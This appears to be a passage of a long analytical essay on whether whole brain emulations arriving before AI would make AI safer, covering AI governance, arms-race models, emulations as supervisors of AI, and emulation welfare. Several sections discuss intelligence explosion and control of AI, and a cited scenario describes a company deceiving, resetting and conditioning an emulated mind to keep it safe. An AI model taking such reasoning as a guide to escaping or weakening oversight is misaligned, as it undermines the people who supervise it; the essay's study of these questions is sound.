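AI is a closer comparison, since it also involves valuable software, large data centres and rival states. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish plans for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Most of the leading companies published plans, but no authority could enforce them. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its plan that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration.

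Binding rules took longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators extended it to general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The first duties on makers of those models applied in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring.

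California passed a narrower law faster. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. It doesn't limit what they may build. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

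Governments have managed to require disclosure within one to three years, but no treaty yet limits how dangerous an AI system may be. This suggests that governments could readily set up a public register of scans for emulations. Firm limits on copying would be much harder to impose, because they would cost the leading companies far more than disclosure does.

However, a world where emulations came first might have more capable governments than this one. Competent governments are one of the things that could bring about the long halt in AI development that emulations would probably need to come first. Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 30% chance of being competent enough to handle emulations. Suppose also that emulations come first 20% of the time with such governments and 2% of the time without them. The chance that governments are competent, given that emulations came first,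 is then

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 81%.

The result depends heavily on the 2% chance that emulations come first without competent governments. That chance could be higher, because a war that destroyed the chip factories or a panicked ban that soon fell apart could also delay AI. If it were 10%, the result would drop to 46%. Anyone who uses today's AI policy to predict how governments would treat emulations should allow for this difference, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument.

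### Conditions that helped

Nearly every circumstance favoured the ozone treaty. Efforts to regulate emulations would have many of the same advantages while emulations were expensive, but would lose most of them once emulations became cheap.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Expensive emulations | Cheap emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that voters can see | A hole on satellite maps | Little at first | Lost jobs, but also cheaper goods |
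| Few producers | A handful of large companies | A few projects | Anyone with enough chips |
| A cheap substitute | Ready within years | Biological workers | Only AI |
| Cheating that outsiders can detect | Air samples | Chips and electricity use | Hard to detect |
| Time to correct mistakes | Decades | Perhaps ten years | Possibly months |

Visible harm is the most awkward of these, because when governments could most easily act, the news about emulations might be mostly good, such as a brilliant surgeon who can work in ten hospitals at once. Legislators would have to restrict something popular because of what a cheaper version might do.

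Existing institutions would at least understand the problem. In the discussion that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easy they are to grasp, from asteroids through global warming and engineered viruses to nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments stopped understanding the dangers somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought officials understood more than that, and believed that the US military's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Emulations seem easier to explain than engineered viruses, because anyone can imagine losing a job to copies of a colleague.

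Self-interest is a bigger obstacle. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year in 1966, and the world had eradicated it by 1979. MIRI notes that the United States spent about $100 million on routine smallpox vaccination in 1968, so eradicating the disease abroad would save it money. But a country that limited the copying of emulations would give up money and possibly military strength. It would need assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

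Promises alone would not provide that assurance. In *Elites and AI*, the computer scientist Bill Joy calls America's decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example" of restraint. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors. An agreement on emulations would need them from the start, while there were only a few large data centres to visit.

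Dangers can also grow because nobody is responsible for them. Sinick's study of the 2008 financial crisis suggests that regulators missed some risks because no agency was responsible for them. Emulations would affect the work of labour ministries, election officials, company regulators and armies, and each could reasonably leave the problem to the others. Governments could fix this at little expense by making one agency responsible for scans and copies before the first human emulation runs.

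A gradual start would also give institutions practice. In the same collection of opinions, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects that before people face each difficult problem in controlling AI, they will have solved slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes. The same could happen with emulations if their numbers grew from twenty to two thousand over several years. For example, a court that had settled a dispute between a woman and her copy would be better prepared for later ones.

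But practice helps only if governments can still reverse their mistakes. The first version of the ozone treaty was too weak, and the companies that benefited could not stop governments from tightening it. If a country gave every copy of an emulation a vote and regretted it a year later, the copies might already have enough votes to keep the law.

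## Building AI in a world that already has emulations

Building AI badly is the mistake that governments could least easily reverse, and having emulations would not stop anyone from making it. A researcher capable of designing AI could presumably do it sooner as an emulation, because she would have more working hours in each calendar year and could share the work with copies of herself.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk that drew on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon therefore said that emulation "is not a stable state". A stable state is one that the world stays in once it gets there. Extinction is stable, and Salamon thought totalitarianism and an intelligence explosion were too. In an intelligence explosion, AI repeatedly designs better AI, whether or not people keep control of it. A world of emulations would eventually lead either to AI or to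 a lasting end to AI research. But the present world is unstable as well, so she compared the two, and thought emulations probably improved the chances of a good outcome.

### The pressure to build AI

Emulations would remove some of the reasons for building AI. Firms want workers they can copy, speed up and restart, and they would already have them. Another reason is that AI could extend people's lives. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that almost everyone now alive will by default be dead within a century, so people who care mainly about those already living have a reason to hurry. If scanning offered another way to survive, at least to those who think their copy would still be them, they would have less reason to risk rushing AI.

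The remaining pressure to build AI would be strong. A brain's design limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, while AI developers can choose any design, so Bostrom expects mature AI to make emulations obsolete except as a way to preserve particular people. An employer who rents 10,000 chips to run one emulated engineer could save almost all of that rent by switching to AI that did her job on ten. Laws that protected emulations would add to the pressure, since AI would probably have no right to rest, retire or refuse deletion.

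A richer world could also spend more on AI even if AI were a lower priority. If AI's share of output fell to a tenth of what it had been, but the economy grew a thousandfold, spending on AI would rise a hundredfold. Growth of that size would take ten months if output doubled every month, and 15 years if it doubled every 18 months.

Salamon and Shulman treated AI as a problem that researchers still had to solve. But if emulations came first only because AI research had been halted, AI might be a few years of work away when the first emulation ran, and thousands of people would remember how to do that work.

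### How a four-year lead becomes 4,000 years

In an arms race, each side is tempted to skimp on safety to go faster, but a side that is far ahead has time to be careful. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If a country had the same lead in emulation and ran its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safe AI before a rival caught up. In Bostrom's more extreme version, a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000 provide 50,000 subjective years, and many copies share the work. If the leader used those six months to become a singleton, its researchers could take as long as they liked, but a plan that depends on a singleton no longer relies on ordinary institutions.

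The hardware limits on speed make these figures much smaller. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of work and a six-month lead gives two and a half. Twenty years would still be useful, since research on making advanced AI safe is only a little older than that.

Research by early emulations would also be very expensive. At the 2026 memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour per emulation, running a team of 20 for six months would cost about $3.5 billion and produce 50 person-years of work, or $70 million per person-year. The same money would pay 14,000 biological researchers for the same period at $500,000 a year each. A few emulations could follow one long line of thought faster than any biological team, but otherwise the argument holds only if emulations are cheap. The country that made the first emulation might not be the first to make them cheap.

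### Preparation and supervision

Another of Salamon's reasons was that people could prepare more of the safety measures in advance, because emulations are a fairly well-known kind of mind. In her 2011 abstract, she suggested using psychology to choose whom to scan and mechanism design to plan the institutions where the emulations work. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which selfish people do best by behaving as the designer wants. For example, a laboratory could pay its emulated reviewers for each genuine flaw they found in an AI, and nothing extra for finishing early. Such preparation mostly makes the arrival of emulations safer. It helps with AI only indirectly, because an orderly society can better supervise a dangerous project.

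Many copies of fast emulations could also watch an AI more closely than biological humans can. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that they could help teach it. Some proposals have an AI learn what people value by observing them and getting their feedback on its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply far more feedback per day. Other proposals connect an AI to a human nervous system so that the person's desires steer the AI. An emulated brain should be easier to connect because it is already software, and it could run fast enough to keep up with the AI.

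Bostrom agrees that emulations would narrow the gap between the supervisors and the AI, but he gives this little weight because the gap could still be wide. Also, until an hour of an emulation's subjective time costs about as much as an hour of a biological reviewer's time, biological reviewers can do more checking for the same money, so emulations are worth using only where speed is essential.

### Slower computers and longer lives

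A computer seems slower to a faster mind. A machine that does a billion operations a second does only a million per experienced second for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. Salamon connected this with Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. As computers improve, people can build powerful AI with less understanding of what they are doing. But faster computers would also speed up emulations, so from their point of view the understanding required would stop falling. Researchers with a lot of time to think and relatively little computing power would have to understand their designs instead of relying on brute force.

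This argument works if computers improve by performing each step faster. If they improve mainly because factories make more chips, AI developers can use the extra chips, but an emulation cannot run much faster because signals still take time to travel between its parts. The computing available to AI per hour that emulations experience would then keep rising.

Slow computers would also hold back safety research, much of which now consists of experiments on trained models. A three-month training run would feel like 15 months to an emulation running at five times human speed, and like 250 years to one running at a thousand times human speed. Researchers might produce centuries of theory between tests, and it would be hard to know how much of it to trust.

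Salamon's remaining hope was that emulations would take a longer view. They might never die of old age, so they would have more to lose from a disaster. They would also have lived through one radical change in technology, which might make them take warnings about the next one seriously. Eth supports this hope with Hanson's forecasts, in which emulations are more patient and law-abiding than people today and more concerned with preparing for big disasters. But Eth concedes that the same forecasts describe a far more competitive economy, where firms might decide that AI safeguards are too expensive.

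In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to be copies that are made for one short task and end when it is done. Such a copy may care about the next century for the sake of her other copies, but she has no long life of her own to protect. Retired emulations running at slow speeds would more naturally think about the long term. Hanson expects them to side with biological humans in favour of stability, though they would probably have little say in how a laboratory is run.

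### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom replies that if emulations came first, humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because it would still have to face AI afterwards.

Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations leads to an unacceptable outcome, and *a* the chance that AI does so if it comes directly. Let *b* be the chance that AI does so in a world that has already come through the arrival of emulations. The emulation route can fail at the first step, or it can pass the first step and fail at the second, so it is safer only if

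*e* + (1 − *e*)*b* < *a*, which means *b* < (*a* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

If *e* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, *b* has to be below 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22. Emulations would then have to reduce the risk from AI by about a quarter just to offset the risk they add. The reduction needed depends heavily on how dangerous AI would have been without emulations.

| Risk if AI comes directly (*a*) | Risk from emulations (*e*) | Later AI risk (*b*) must be below | Reduction needed |
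|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 56% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 58% |
| 12% | 10% | 2% | 81% |

People can agree about everything emulations would do and still disagree about whether they should come first. Bostrom thinks emulations would probably make the later arrival of AI safer, but he finds it "very unclear" whether the total risk would be lower. He thinks the emulation route should attract only those who are quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to manage AI. Eth is one of them, and he considers giving AI human values a Herculean task. He thinks that if a highly competent team of emulations couldn't do it, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

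Eth also thinks *e* is small, because the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none of them has taken over. This argument is less convincing, since none of those people could make a million copies of themselves.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, discuss what *e* depends on. They conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, and that slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think it is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft, and more likely to upset the balance between states if they can't. The first point is a problem for anyone who hopes that a halt in AI will let emulations come first, because the longer the halt lasts, the more computing power may be available to the first emulation, and the higher *e* becomes.

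Hanson gives a reason to expect a low *b*. In his account, emulations would fit into existing jobs, firms and cities, and AI developers would later borrow parts of emulated brains and design their systems to work in that economy. AI would then replace emulations gradually and inherit more of today's institutions than if it had replaced biological humans directly. But he assumed a long interval between emulations and AI. In 2016 he estimated that emulations would arrive within roughly a century and ordinary AI in two to four centuries. If AI were only a few years of work away when emulations arrived, this gradual adjustment would have little time to happen unless the halt continued.

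The inequality only tests whether emulations should come first. For ordinary institutions to be good enough, the total risk must also be low, and at the break-even point in the first example it is 30% on either route. If an acceptable outcome had to be 90% likely, and emulations carried a 5% risk, *b* would have to be below about 5%.

### Improving emulations by trial and selection

A laboratory might also create a superintelligence, a mind far better than any person at nearly all mental work, by improving emulations instead of designing AI. It could repeat the trial and error that Shulman imagined, starting each round from the copies that did best on the previous round's tests.

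If a round left 900 of its thousand copies impaired, and the law required the laboratory to store them instead of erasing them, the disks alone would cost about $18 million, at $20,000 per copy. Many people would refuse to have copies of themselves used this way. The volunteers would therefore be people who weren't horrified by the method, and they are unlikely to be the most careful people available.

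The tests would also measure ability and ignore character. Suppose that each round shifts an emulation's compassion by a tenth of a standard deviation in a random direction. After 100 rounds the shifts would partly cancel out, leaving a typical change of

0.1 × √100 = 1

standard deviation, which is within the normal range of people. But if less compassionate copies did slightly better on the tests, so that each round also lowered compassion by 0.05, the total fall would be about 5 standard deviations, and almost nobody alive is that far below average. (The numbers are invented, but a small steady bias really does overtake random drift.)

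A cautious laboratory could leave long gaps between rounds of improvement, giving the copies time to work out how to protect their values before the next one. It could also stop once the copies were somewhat cleverer than any human and set them to work on safe AI. Salamon warned that brains can become "inhuman fast" once people start editing them. Eth is more hopeful because emulations wouldn't want to turn into someone they disapproved of.

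He even suggests that a well-coordinated group of emulations from different cultures would begin to embody Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. An AI built on this idea would act only where those wishes agreed. But a few dozen volunteers in one data centre would represent humanity poorly, and nobody else would have agreed to let them decide.

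When this method fails, the result may be less extreme than a failed AI. The hope for emulations is motivated by the view that an AI with badly chosen goals would probably kill everyone. A modified emulation starts with human values and might lose only some of them. It might keep biological humans safe and fed but prevent most of the good the future could have held. That outcome would meet the lower thresholds for good enough but not the highest. But people can be cruel, so a modified emulation could also create a future worse than extinction, which an AI that was indifferent to people would have little reason to do.

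Governments would at least have some time to notice that emulations were being improved. To find out whether a modified copy has become a better scientist, someone has to let it do some science. If that takes a year of the copy's experience, 20 rounds of modification and testing at five times human speed would take four years. Unmodified emulations running at the same speed could follow the whole process.

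All of these precautions slow a laboratory down, so they work only if everyone who can modify emulations adopts them. That requires either strict regulation or a monopoly on the technique. A monopoly would prevent reckless competition, but one owner would control the most powerful minds on Earth. TsviBT, who opposes emulation research in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, accepts that a person who improved herself in this way might be able to stop AI from killing everyone, but warns that she would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

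### When everyone has fast researchers

A government could use the extra time for safety, but its rivals would eventually have fast researchers too. Suppose that one country gets emulations *L* years before its rival, and that emulated researchers in both work at *k* times human speed. Both countries begin work on AI at the same moment and need the same amount of research to build a careless version. By the time the rival gets emulations, it has done *L* years of work and the leader has done *kL*. After that they advance at the same rate. The leader can therefore spend *S* additional years of research on safety and still finish first if

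*S* < (*k* − 1)*L*.

| Lead over the rival | Safety research at 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| Two weeks | 8 weeks | 4 years | 38 years |
| Six months | 2 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| Four years | 16 years | 396 years | 3,996 years |

Researchers' speed doesn't help unless they have a lead over their rivals. Espionage could greatly shorten that lead, because a rival that already had brain scans and chips might need to steal only the model of how neurons work.

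The atomic bomb is also a discouraging example of how governments use a lead. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) describes the Baruch plan, America's 1946 offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. An international agency would have controlled uranium mining and other nuclear technology, and the great powers would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote him, and an arms race followed. The United States had built more than a hundred bombs by the time the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, four years after the first American test.

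States might have even stronger reasons to race for AI. Shulman (2011) notes that a lead in AI could bring an overwhelming military advantage. Bostrom adds that a country might attack its rival in desperation if it saw itself falling behind.

He also describes a simple model of such a race. Each team's performance is its ability plus luck, minus a penalty for the safety precautions it takes, and the team with the highest performance builds the first AI. If all the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team ends up taking none. The danger rises with the number of teams and falls when differences in ability matter more, because skipping precautions is then less likely to change who wins.

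Fast researchers don't change this result if every team has them, because all the teams finish sooner but in the same order. Emulations might even make the teams more equal, since rival laboratories could rent copies of the same few brilliant people.

In the model, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another's abilities, because teams in a close race take more risks. Inspectors who counted chips to enforce a treaty might reveal those abilities, which is a good reason for them to report only whether a country has broken the rules.

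The halt on AI that let emulations come first is one reason to expect institutions to use the time well. If governments agreed to and enforced it, they would already have inspectors, chip registers and some experience of stopping AI projects. They would only need to keep an existing rule, which is easier than agreeing on a new one during a race. Inspections that protected emulations from illegal copying would also uncover many secret AI projects, because both activities need many chips. Shulman also thinks groups of loyal copies could help solve global coordination problems, despite the danger they pose to human values.

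Emulations would also have selfish reasons to support the halt. AI that did their jobs on a thousandth of the hardware would drive their wages below the cost of running them. Most would have no land or shares to fall back on, so they might be deleted. Biological workers have similar worries now, but they don't need a data centre to stay alive. The owners of the hardware would have reason to oppose the halt, because they could earn far more by running AI on it. Much would depend on which group had more influence over governments.

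The case against is that fast researchers would make the halt hard to maintain. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, worries that an intelligence explosion, whether it began with AI or with emulations, would leave biological humans no time to deliberate or supervise. Suppose there is a 1% chance, for every year that researchers experience, that some group breaks the halt. The halt would then last an average of 100 years if researchers worked at human speed, 20 years at five times that speed, and about five weeks at a thousand times. The last figure is too pessimistic, because a secret project also needs buildings and electricity, which faster thinking would not speed up as much. But both would be easier to get in a world that was rapidly building data centres, and the number of chips an AI needs would keep falling.

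Institutions could probably use the extra time if emulations ran at about five times human speed, were still expensive, and arrived while a halt on AI development was working. Governments would then have years to act, and inspectors could still find the chips. If the halt had already collapsed, a six-month lead would give a careful government about two years of additional safety research, but it would have to rely on its own estimate of how far behind its rivals were. Emulations therefore seem more useful to institutions for prolonging an agreement to halt than for winning a race.

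Governments would also need a way to end a halt, unless they meant to ban AI for good. Based on Bostrom's model, they could merge the teams, or give each a stake in the others' success so that none would lose everything by coming second. Public funds that owned shares in foreign companies would give countries a small stake of this kind. A joint laboratory would do more, with emulated researchers from every member state checking one another's work. Governments have shared laboratories before, such as the particle physics centre CERN, which European states founded in 1954, but never for a technology that could decide a war. They would probably find it easiest to agree on a joint AI laboratory before any of them had emulations, while nobody knew who would be ahead.

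## The welfare of emulations and how much value is kept

Suppose existing institutions work well enough that biological humans live comfortably on dividends while emulations do the work. Econlib (2016) calls this a very comforting future, because emulations would dominate biological humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. But in a world of 10 billion biological humans and 10 trillion emulations, biological humans would be about one person in a thousand. So if emulations have experiences, whether this outcome is good enough depends mostly on what their lives are like.

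### Unhappy minds that want to live

Hanson argued about this online with Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson thought emulations would have roughly the quality of life that people have now, and would add trillions of lives worth living to those of the billions of biological humans who would exist anyway. That sounded good to him.

Armstrong expected mass death among emulations that were unhappy but loved life. He accepted Hanson's prediction of subsistence wages and considered which minds would last. Those that didn't want to live would die out, and those that held out for higher pay would lose their jobs to copies that accepted less. The survivors would want to live and would work for subsistence wages, but they would be happy only if happiness made them better workers.

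He also argued that ordinary bad luck would kill most of them. Some jobs pay slightly less than expected, and an emulation with no savings can't then pay for her hardware. If half of all jobs fell short and every shortfall meant deletion, the chance of surviving ten jobs would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Copies of luckier emulations would replace the dead, so the population could stay large while nearly everyone in it died. Armstrong did not accept that copying one person makes up for killing another who wanted to live.

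The death rate would probably be much lower than that. Insurance against a bad job mostly moves money from lucky emulations to unlucky ones, so it would add little to average costs. Copies of one person could also pool their risks without an insurer. Obsolescence is harder to insure against, because if somebody trained a better accountant, a million copies of the old one might lose their jobs on the same day.

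Hanson replied that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death if ending a copy counts as death. But he said emulations need not live in terror of it. He suspected that Armstrong thought most animals, and most people in history, had lives not worth living, and that Armstrong wanted people like himself to stay in charge. Armstrong answered that he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous. He would accept a future without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself to avoid one with a lot of death and little choice.

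In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson compares people who reject the emulation future to parents who disown a child. Foragers criticised farmers, and farmers criticised industrial society, so he asks critics to study how emulations would see their own lives before condemning them. This advice is reasonable, but it works only if emulations' opinions of their lives are good evidence of how well those lives go.

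### What a wish to live proves

Hanson himself predicted in 1994 that selection would leave most emulations valuing life "even when life is hard or short". If so, their wish to live says little about whether their lives are good. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people with good lives want to go on living, and so do 60% of people with bad ones. Learning that somebody wants to live then raises the chance that her life is good from 50% to

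0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

If selection had raised those figures to 99.9% and 99% among emulations, the same wish would raise the chance only to 50.2%.

A mind can also want something without enjoying it. In a 2020 experiment at the University of Michigan, researchers used light to stimulate part of a rat's amygdala whenever the rat touched a rod that gave electric shocks. Rats began to seek out the rod and touch it repeatedly. An employer with enough control over an emulated brain might create a similar craving for work. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman say people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

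People can also want to continue lives they would not have chosen to start. One participant in the online argument, a translator, could not tell whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad, and saw no reason to create someone else to live the same life. But the translator did not want to die, and had a husband, a cat and plans for a holiday to look forward to.

How much this matters depends on what makes a life good. If a good life consists of pleasant experience, an emulation's wish to live is weak evidence that her life is good. If it consists of getting what one wants, Hanson's case is stronger while she is alive, because she wants to live and does, and Armstrong's is stronger when someone deletes her against her will.

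Living conditions are better evidence of emulations' welfare. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argues that being poor is not like being a slave. He says emulations would work long hours, but would not be hungry, cold or sick unless they wanted to be, and their virtual surroundings would look luxurious. Another participant replies that comfort soon stops adding much to happiness, and that competition would remove anyone distracted from work by comfort.

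Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty do not think life on very little is just as enjoyable. Hunger and illness presumably explain part of this, and emulations could avoid both, but they would still face the insecurity of being poor. Most healthy people who work long hours in a job they like seem to find their lives worth living. The hopeful case is therefore fairly strong for faithful copies of people who enjoy their work, but weak for emulations whose owners have edited them to put up with anything.

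### Forgetting an afternoon or dying

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes an emulation who makes a thousand copies of herself every day for short jobs. Only one version of her goes on to the next day. If each copy works for two hours while she rests for 16, she and the copies together spend 2,000 of their 2,016 hours working, more than 99%. Yet the one who continues remembers a life of leisure. Anyone who surveyed the emulations still running at the end of the day would miss nearly all the work.

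Hanson expects most copies to see being ended after a job as forgetting rather than dying, like somebody at a party who knows they won't remember the evening. He expects this because the attitude would be useful to them, but its usefulness doesn't show that it is correct.

The comparison with forgetting a party seems fair for a copy who has existed for two hours, but it is much less convincing for one who has spent ten years in another city and married there. There is no obvious point between these cases at which forgetting becomes death, so legislators would have to choose one, as they do with the voting age.

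A right to storage instead of deletion would make short jobs expensive. Storing a copy would cost about $200 at first, even if only 1% of her data differed from the original's and her host stored only that part. She would earn $100 from a two-hour job at $50 an hour. The right would therefore end most very short jobs until storage became much cheaper.

### Lives barely worth living

Hanson's verdict also depends on whether adding people makes the world better. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, so adding people helps as long as their lives are worth living. Parfit pointed out that, on this view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

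The table compares the total view with two alternatives. It assumes 10 trillion emulations and 10 billion biological humans, with each biological human having a welfare of 100. Zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. A critical-level view counts only welfare above some minimum, here 2, and subtracts any shortfall.

| View | No emulations | Emulations with a welfare of 1 | Emulations with a welfare of 50 |
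|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 11 trillion | 501 trillion |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1.1 | 50 |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | 0.98 trillion | −9 trillion | 481 trillion |

Hanson expects emulations to live about as well as people do now, so his argument does not depend on accepting the repugnant conclusion. A subsistence wage need not mean a life barely worth living. If he is right about their quality of life, the result is good on both the total and the critical-level view. On the average view, it could still be worse than a world with no emulations, because biological humans would be even better off.

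*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that happy but very short-lived beings might make the world worse on a critical-level view, because each life contains too little good to reach the critical level. But if a copy is part of somebody's longer life, and deleting her only means that person forgets an afternoon, she doesn't count as a separate short life.

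Even the total view gives no reason to keep emulations at bare subsistence. Suppose spending 10% more on each emulation would give her enough rest to raise her welfare from 1 to 5. The same money would support 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 91% as many emulations, but total welfare would be 0.91 × 5 ≈ 4.5 times as high. A firm that gave its emulations this rest when its competitors didn't would lose business, but a law limiting working hours at every firm could achieve it. Hanson doubted that people could choose between very different futures, but thought they might make small adjustments. A law on rest would be a small adjustment with a large effect. The law would also need to cover emulations abroad, or the work would move there.

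### If emulations feel nothing

All of this assumes that emulations are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. Bostrom and Shulman think sufficiently faithful emulations would be, because in their view consciousness depends on the structure of a computation and not on what carries it out. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded during the process, she would go on sincerely describing vivid colours she no longer saw, which seems hard to believe.

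The philosopher John Searle held that running the right program is not enough to produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Integrated information theory, which Bostrom and Shulman also reject, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On that theory, an ordinary computer running a perfect model of a brain might have almost no experience, while a machine with different wiring might have much more.

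The New Atlantis doubts that anybody can separate a mind from its brain as information, because information, as far as anyone knows, exists only in something physical that represents it. But an emulation would also have a physical basis, in its chips. The objection is therefore stronger against the scanned person surviving than against the emulation feeling something.

An emulation's testimony could not settle the dispute, since a faithful copy would say she was conscious whether or not she was. If emulations aren't conscious, their low wages harm nobody. Econlib compares such workers to a toaster, which doesn't eat bread and can't envy its owner, and concludes that humanity's future could then be extremely bright.

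That is too optimistic for anyone who agreed to a scan in the hope of surviving it, because they would have died. The hope of a large and valuable future would also be lost if unconscious emulations spread through the galaxy, since almost all of their activity would benefit nobody. Competition might lead to the same outcome if it removed consciousness from minds that were originally conscious.

Doubt about whether emulations are conscious doesn't make their welfare negligible. With 10 trillion of them, even a 1% chance that they are conscious gives an expected 100 billion conscious emulations, ten times the number of biological humans in the example.

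### Keeping emulations safe and treating them well

Some measures that would protect biological humans could make emulations' lives worse. Earlier proposals included staged bribes, fake invitations to join a conspiracy, constant recording and frequent resets. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that making conscious digital minds safe could easily involve wronging them deeply.

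They illustrate this with a story in which AI causes disasters in the 2030s and governments ban more advanced systems. By 2080, emulation has become the most promising route to artificial general intelligence. A company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks her into believing she has escaped, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It makes her feel fear or anxiety about forbidden thoughts until she stops having them. For office work, it repeatedly resets her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

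Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. Besides destroying copies and causing suffering, OpenMind deceives, brainwashes, confines and spies on her. It exploits her labour, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Arguably, it wrongs her by creating her for its own purposes when it can foresee the other nine wrongs. They add that a mind unlike ours might suffer in ways nobody has thought of, so avoiding all ten might not be enough.

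OpenMind could try to compensate Emma with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since many people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. Pleasure for a later Emma also cannot compensate an earlier one whom the company deleted.

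Emulations of particular people should need less of this treatment. A faithful copy of a sane adult starts with coherent thoughts and human motives, whereas OpenMind has to produce Emma's thoughts and motives by trial and error. Early hardware would also limit the scale of any abuse. One stage of Emma's training involves about 10 million years of experience over just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, this would require roughly a million emulations running at once. All the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000.

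Volunteers could agree before their scans to later tests, including secret ones. Some police forces already test their officers with fake bribes, and the officers know this can happen. A law could also require laboratories to store test copies instead of deleting them, and to limit how many they make. These are ordinary reforms, but a laboratory that followed them would fall behind rivals that didn't, and Bradley and Saad expect OpenMind to use that excuse. Welfare rules would therefore need the same inspectors and agreements as safety rules.

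### A good future that misses most of the value

An outcome could be good for biological humans and emulations alike and still fall far short of what was possible. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that this is a bigger loss than most people realise. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving world achieves on average 10% of the value of the best futures people could realistically reach. Removing every risk to survival would then gain

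0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of that best value, while making every surviving world ideal would gain

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

MacAskill says assumptions like these are close to his own views, but admits that improving a surviving world may be harder than preventing a catastrophe.

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, in a peaceful world with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Such a world would easily meet most people's idea of good enough. But its inhabitants could be content and still make mistakes, such as staying small when they could have filled other galaxies, or banning the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

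The essay suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If there are five independent factors and every score is equally likely, the average future keeps (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the possible value. A world that scored 0.8 on all five would keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A world that scored 1 on four factors but 0.1 on its treatment of emulations would keep 10%.

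These figures are low because the factors are multiplied together. If they were averaged instead, the same two worlds would keep 80% and 82% of the value. Multiplying makes sense for the number of people and the quality of their lives, since a huge population of empty lives is worth nothing. It is less clear that a happy, free society would lose most of its value if its people were all rather similar.

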